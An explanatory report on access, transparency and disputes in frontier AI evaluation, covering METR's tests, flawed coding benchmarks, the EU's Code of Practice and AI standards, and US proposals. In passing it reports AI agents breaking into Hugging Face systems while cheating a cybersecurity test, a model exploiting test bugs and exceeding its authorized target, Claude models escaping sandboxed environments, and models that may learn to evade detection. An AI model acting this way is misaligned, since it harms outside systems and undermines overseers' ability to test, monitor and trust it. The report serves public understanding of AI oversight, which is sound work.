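A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model privately or alter it, so Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Outside testers normally send a model questions over the internet and record its answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June.

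OpenAI has since gone further with a few outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise to give them access to saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Anthropic lets METR see much of its internal material but generally not the design of its models, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will try to share design details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

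Developers also hold versions of their models without safeguards. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a test of it measures the model and its safeguards together. Testers need a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do if they failed. OpenAI gave METR one for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve its published account. METR says the staff checked only for confidential material, under an informal understanding, and that METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on secret information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

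AI developers keep some test results private. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but withholds some passages. In March, METR (2026) reviewed one such report in full. For another report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material Anthropic had shown it: five withheld passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) had concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, questions and framing of a survey Anthropic had cited about how people used the model. A reader of the public version might have noticed the same weaknesses, but could not have known whether the withheld passages made up for them.

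Outsiders cannot assess some other results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model never went beyond its authorized target in a test that sets difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its target 48% of the time. OpenAI designed the test and announced the score, so outsiders have to rely on its report.

A score also depends on the tester's skill. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on which GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves instead, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (It estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

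OpenAI published the two settings, so other testers can now use them. But it had a reason to look for them, because a higher score makes the model more attractive to customers. A developer has much less reason to look when a high score would bring stricter rules, as it might on a test of hacking ability, and an outside tester may not know that a better setting exists.

Finally, developers have the records of what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days and eventually six. The investigators had so much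 material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Wagner described the same difficulty for environmental groups.

California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Outsiders can't easily check that number unless the court makes OpenAI produce its records.

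### Disputed measurements

Even with full access, opponents could disagree about what a test result means. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids, more often than any public model METR had tried with the same software. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

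| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything near 270 hours.

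Suppose a rule required extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours (an invented threshold). GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two methods. A developer could argue that cheating doesn't count as completing the task. An advocate could reply that exploiting a bug takes skill, and that a model that does so needs more precautions. Each argument has merit, but each suits the party making it, as air monitoring suited the asbestos manufacturers.

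METR also considered OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This approach seems sensible, but a rule can't easily prescribe it, and METR had to rely on OpenAI for some of the scores.

In September ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle games, tested GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of software. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard software, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The best score was 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see. The choice of software mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and 35.2% without them.

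ARC Prize thinks both scores are useful. The standard software tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the other version shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but news reports can leave the labels out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software.

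The woodstove committee could accept two test methods because laboratories had to show that the results were equivalent. The two ARC Prize scores are not equivalent, so a committee on AI would have to decide whether it wanted to compare companies or find the most a model could do.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real software projects, to show their models' progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set. The best model at the time failed 19% of the tasks, so flawed tasks could account for most of its failures.

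OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could recite details of some tasks or their solutions, evidently because they had appeared in that model's training data. An outsider can test for this by questioning the model, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models, but only the developer can search the training data.

OpenAI advised everyone to switch to a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Models had already scored as high as 80.3%, and a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so some of the successes must have come from broken tasks. Some tasks had checks that let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial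 Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

To its credit, OpenAI published faults in tests it had recommended. But the faults an audit finds depend on which tasks it checks. In the first audit, OpenAI examined tasks that a model had often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lax. The second started with a search of the whole public set, and engineers judged that lax tests were the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. Developers and critics on a committee might well want to audit different tasks. A rule tied to either benchmark would have relied on an unsound test, as OSHA's clause on slippery steel beams did.

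### Why others distrust the developers

ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" of similar incidents, including one involving an Australian government website, after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organizations' real systems. Outsiders still can't tell how many incidents a company hasn't disclosed, or how long it waited to report the others.

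METR draws a more favourable conclusion from such reports. It took OpenAI's disclosure of incidents inside the company as a sign that OpenAI could catch dangerous tendencies in its models. But METR might become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. This resembles the silence that Dye analysed, because a clean record could mean that there is nothing to find or that nobody can find it, a suspicion that didn't fall on a stove maker whose stoves kept passing inspection.

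In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down. But a committee would have to remember that a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise as easily as it made it, and that outsiders can't check whether safeguards are adequate.

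AI companies have also changed their promises about openness during negotiations. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic's position appears to have softened within days.

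OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute alone could make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

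### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic acted on its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it will let outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. Their role is close to that of the neutral analyst ACUS proposed in 1985. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can object publicly to these redactions without revealing the removed material.

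OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. The terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model design |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Needs approval to publish |
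| METR at OpenAI | Alignment (whether models do as intended) and monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

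(The Anthropic rows follow Reuters, and the OpenAI rows follow ITPro and Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and critics think these terms fall well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)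 agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge, but welcomed the programme because the partners were credible and OpenAI had started it voluntarily.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and another is how the evaluators are paid. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, only access to models and credit for using them, but Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

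The results so far are better than the arrangements might suggest. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May, before it had any right to employee-like access. In October it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found new weaknesses. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a spring pilot study involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still can't see the missing passages, but they know whether a reviewer who has seen them thinks they are important.

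Governments and rivals have tested models too. OpenAI has a voluntary agreement with the UK AI Security Institute and a similar one with its American counterpart. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that this work improved the company's safeguards against biological misuse, though this is OpenAI's own assessment. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A rival has the technical skill that many advocates lack and some reason to look for faults, but it is less likely to expose a weakness that its own models share or to argue for a stricter rule that would also bind it.

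### How the gap compares with older industries

A committee on AI would face much the same problem with costs as one on boilers. Some costs are easy to see, such as the $26,000 for ARC Prize's standard test of Astra. But only the developer knows what it would lose by delaying a release for three months, and the figure depends on computing and training plans that it treats as commercial secrets.

The knowledge gap is wider on how well controls perform. An engineer can inspect a filter for wear, and a stove can't detect that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test it was taking, so good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. But developers share some of outsiders' ignorance. One of the Hugging Face investigators admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. Shared ignorance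 can make it easier to agree on a joint study, as it did for the parties to the eelgrass dispute.

Outsiders can in some ways measure AI more easily than they could measure coke ovens. ARC Prize and METR write their own tests, and anyone can try a public model without the developer's help, whereas a union couldn't test an oven without the owner's help. But tests of AI go out of date much faster. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A committee might have to replace the test it chose at its first meeting before it finishes negotiating.

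## How Europe negotiated its code and standards for AI

The European Union had to write rules for AI while the methods of testing it were still changing. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets duties for companies that offer AI in Europe, but leaves much of the technical detail to others. The European Commission (the EU's executive) asked a group of experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It also asked two private standards bodies to write technical standards for systems the Act calls high-risk, including some used in schools, workplaces and courts.

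Work on both the Code and the standards brought together companies that held most of the facts and critics who distrusted them. Neither process was a negotiated rulemaking, because neither required the consent of every interest. The experts finished the Code about ten weeks late, whereas the standards fell more than a year behind schedule.

### Thirteen experts hold the pen

In 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them put their names to the safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, those responsible for the chapter described themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Thaw had recommended giving independent specialists seats beside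 the industry's representatives, but the Commission went further by letting the specialists write the text.

More than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups that drew on insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Participants could comment in writing on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the chairs decided what to change. No participant could block the text. Only the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve it.

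Model developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. A little over 30 were invited, including 15 US companies. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers never circulated the minutes they had promised. In the large meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute their microphones to reply. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights group, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

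Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Both complaints can be true, because developers were fewer than one in ten of the organisations but spoke directly with the people writing the text much more than the others did.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The chairs also needed to learn things that only developers knew. But a company is unlikely to reveal trade secrets in a room with 30 competitors, so secrecy is a poor reason for withholding the minutes, though it would be a better one for meeting companies individually. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press in June 2025, objected that leading US companies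 also had individual meetings and that only they had seen the latest text.

The Commission hired three consultancies to help run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and Accenture, which works with several developers, had bought another. According to insiders, the consultants mainly organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But whoever summarises comments from 400 organisations affects which ones the chairs notice. On an American committee, members who objected to these ties could have rejected the facilitator.

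### What changed between the drafts

The Code's list of "systemic risks" determines which dangers a company has to test for and reduce. The second draft also had a weaker category of additional risks to consider. In lobbying papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue for moving large-scale illegal discrimination into the weaker category, and the third draft moved it there. A company then had to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

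Developers argued that businesses building products on a model were better placed to handle some of its risks. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replied that the Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, even if someone else must assess it too. The dispute was partly legal and partly factual, since a developer may not know how a hospital will use its model, and the hospital can't inspect how the developer trained it.

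The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, the measures for judging whether a company had met its commitments. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This probably left critics more dependent on the companies' own reports. But a measure fixed in March 2025 might not have stayed useful. For example, SWE-bench Verified, the coding test in which OpenAI found so many faulty tasks, would have seemed a reasonable choice at the time.

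A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. The third draft contained several concessions on copyright. One replaced a requirement that companies investigate the copyright status of data they got from others with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about it. If companies minded outside evaluation less, a negotiator could have offered them concessions on copyright in exchange for stronger evaluation. But that trade would have hurt writers, who had no veto over it.

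Companies still thought the Code went too far. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry lobbying paper, called the rules overly prescriptive and said members of civil society led the working groups, although civil society groups were waiting for their workshop. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. After publication, the trade association CCIA said the final version still imposed a disproportionate burden, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

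Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised in February that the Code would not create any extra burden. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, defended the final version in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, saying that developers had won important concessions while he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Each side had a reason to complain whatever the text said, so the complaints from both sides don't show that the chairs struck a fair balance.

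### Who signed, and why refusing was possible

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

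By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

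Whether a company saves money by signing the Code depends on how likely the Commission is to catch it breaking the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that following the Code would cost a company 30, while complying in its own way would cost 20 but carry some risk of a penalty of 60. The company should sign if it thinks the chance of the penalty is above one in six. Meta, which refused to sign, may have thought the Code was expensive or the risk was small, but we can't tell which. The risk must have looked modest for the first year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, access to models or recalls to enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

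The companies also had some leverage. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be a joke if companies didn't sign, so the drafters would want to concede enough to get them to sign. So although a company had no formal veto, it could embarrass the Commission by refusing. Critics had no such leverage, because nobody asked them to sign. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. Others disliked the process but stayed because they feared the text would be weaker if they left.

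The Code's list of signatories therefore records agreement from only one side, the regulated firms. OpenAI's signature shows only that it preferred the Code to proving its compliance alone, whereas NRDC's signature on the woodstove agreement told the public that a critic with a good alternative to signing found the standard acceptable.

Because the Code had separate chapters, xAI could sign the safety chapter without accepting the copyright rules, and its signature is probably worth having. If the Code had been a single package, xAI might have accepted the copyright rules too, or it might not have signed at all. A complainant wanted the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a type of EU law that would give it general validity across the EU. The EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about its institutions, has asked how the Commission decided on this, according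 to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

### Checking compliance since August 2026

In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized a report that the Commission had started to question OpenAI and Anthropic. It had asked how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The EPA used similar legal powers to get cost and sales figures from woodstove makers before the committee had agreed on a standard, whereas the chairs of the Code had to write it without such powers.

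In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers say that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to evaluate models itself, impose fines and remove models from the market. That would make misleading reports riskier for companies, provided that the AI Office has staff who can recognize them.

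Two advisory bodies could help with that. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. The Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests, and on 16 November 2026 its members elected a co-chair from each side. They are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. The Forum gives critics a more equal position than they had in the Code's workshops, but it can only advise. The November meeting was only its second, and members were still discussing whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

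### The standards committee

European standards bodies have written technical rules for products such as toys and medical devices for decades. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together national standards bodies from 34 countries, to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since 2021. Its subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

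CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This is weaker than the default under the US statute, because the committee's chair has to judge whether an opponent is important and an objection substantial. If the committee cannot reach consensus, CEN-CENELEC (2026) allow it to send a draft forward by majority vote.

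Each draft then goes through a 12-week enquiry, in which the public can comment and the national bodies vote. A final vote normally follows. In CEN, a standard passes if 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have 65% of the population of all the countries voting. If all 34 members voted, 19 could outvote the other 15. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* adds a separate count of the votes of one class of members, which decides the result if the two counts differ.

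National bodies cast the votes, not companies, unions or consumer groups. Each body is supposed to collect these groups' views and cast a vote that reflects the balance. A union that loses the argument at home therefore has no vote to reopen it in Europe, whereas a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) said that people from seven countries had once seemed to reach a consensus because they voiced very similar opinions, but "they all have the same line manager".

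Industry's share of the committee is disputed. The campaigners found 143 people who said online that they belonged to it. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. Companies made up 38% of the total, or 55% with consultancies included, so whether industry had a majority depends on how one classifies the consultants, who don't have to reveal their clients.

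The European Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry still made up most of the committee's experts. A year later it told the ombudswoman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half, according to a questionnaire from the committee's inclusiveness group. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on an internal platform. The two counts may also have covered different people, and some consultants may have described themselves as independent.

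The number of participants on each side matters less if one side supplies the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that companies offer their internal policies as a starting text, and that those who already have a policy can shape the discussion. The company official who gave the EPA a 300-page draft had the same advantage.

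But critics are better placed on this committee than the head count suggests. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. These groups can plan on a regular grant, whereas an American agency may pay for a member's expert. In October 2025 the small-business association's working group agreed unanimously on a draft for quality management, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

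The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaigners that global companies wanted European standards as close as possible to international ones. The Commission nevertheless ruled an existing international standard on AI management unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duties, because the standard used "risk" in a different sense and had a different aim. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

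The public can follow much less of this work than of an American committee's. CEN and CENELEC publish neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard, and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified its own role but wrote that important questions about transparency remained.

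### The delays

The standards were due in August 2025, but that April, CEN and CENELEC said the work would extend into 2026, according to Euronews. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, the delay was due to technical complexity, the time it takes to build consensus, and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. Including more people may therefore have slowed the work, though the presentation also described their views as crucial to quality.

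In October 2025 the standards bodies changed their procedure so they could publish the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked that a small group of experts already active on the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the eight-week final vote whenever a draft passed the enquiry vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version of the standard.

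Under CEN's usual rules, a committee can skip the final vote only if it has accepted no technical changes, and national bodies are supposed to vote yes only if they could accept the draft as it stands. Under the new procedure, a national body that wants one clause changed has to vote against the whole draft or wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that working groups would still see and comment on each draft before the enquiry.

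The legal duties were due to apply in August 2026. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There was a good case for waiting, because a company can hardly follow a standard that doesn't exist. But if late standards delay the duties, companies that dislike the duties lose little when the committee is slow. The mild default in the chemical study created the same incentive.

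There is no good evidence that companies stalled on purpose, and the official reasons could explain the delay on their own. When the Commission proposed its changes to the Act in November 2025, ETUC expected them to have little effect on the committee's work (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The Commission could have put more pressure on everyone by preparing its own "common specifications", which the Act lets it write in place of standards. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so for the time being, but might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

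### Why the Code was quicker

| | Code of Practice | AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | 13 appointed experts | Working groups of experts, later a small drafting group for six drafts |
| Who could stop it | The Commission and member states | National bodies by vote; the Commission could refuse to cite it |
| What companies faced without it | Duties from August 2025, which they would have to meet in their own way | Duties from August 2026, until the EU postponed them |
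| Where the facts came from | Workshops, meetings and written comments | Members' contributions, including company policies |
| What was left for later | Enforcement, until August 2026 | Comments, until the next version |

The most likely explanation is that the chairs could settle an argument by choosing a text. CEN and CENELEC turned to a small group when they needed to go faster, so they evidently thought drafting by large groups was part of their problem. The consequences of failing to agree probably mattered too. Developers of general-purpose models knew that their duties would begin in August 2025 with or without a Code, much as the steel companies knew that Congress had set limits for their coke ovens. Makers of high-risk systems had a similar deadline, but the EU moved it.

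The standards were also harder to write than the Code. They cover many kinds of product, and the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard must have clear requirements and reproducible tests before it can be cited. The Code could describe good practice without meeting those criteria, so it might have come out sooner even if the same committee had written it.

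Neither process seems to have included a joint study. When the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list, outsiders couldn't tell whether a developer had shown the chairs good evidence or merely threatened not to sign. The chairs could have reduced this doubt by publishing, with each draft, the evidence behind every major change and saying where they had relied on a company's unsupported claim.

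CEN and CENELEC say that their standards committee, JTC 21, will start on the next version of each fast-tracked standard immediately after publishing the first. But once the Commission has cited the first version, companies can rely on it until the second is ready, and those that like it have no reason to hurry. The drinking-water committee faced the same problem in 1993 and agreed on stricter limits that the EPA would propose if nobody returned to negotiate. JTC 21 could do something similar by naming clauses that will lapse on a fixed date unless it confirms them.

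## How the United States is setting rules for AI evaluation

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. As of December 2026, rules for evaluating AI models could come from voluntary arrangements with the White House, a bill in Congress, a standards body that three developers are planning, or the states. None of these routes uses negotiated rulemaking.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Would they bind developers? | What critics can do |
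|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal standards | Officials and developers | No | No known role |
| FRONTIER Act | A new official in the Commerce Department | Yes, if it becomes law | Comment in writing |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided |
| State laws | State legislatures | Yes | Lobby and testify |

### Voluntary federal testing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models under voluntary arrangements, including one with OpenAI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government see new models before wider release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period. By July, officials were negotiating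 voluntary standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report that Stan summarizes. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use those models in the US and abroad.

Early access to models would let officials run their own tests, but a developer can refuse to grant it. A developer can also reject a proposed benchmark that would make its next model look dangerous and insist on a different one, and apparently no safety group is in the talks to object. The government could gain some leverage by threatening a mandatory rule.

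The White House had considered a body that government and industry would run together, and had drafted an executive order on it. According to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. This gave the three developers, but not their critics, a power similar to the veto that environmental groups gained on the byproducts committee when the EPA promised to act only by consensus.

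In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, eight other companies and six governments signed an international declaration in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the US government have not signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

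### A standards body run by developers

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to set standards for frontier AI. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that he wanted to model it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, rather than create a federal agency. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

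The proposed authority is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the developers' earlier promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. 李 says the working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

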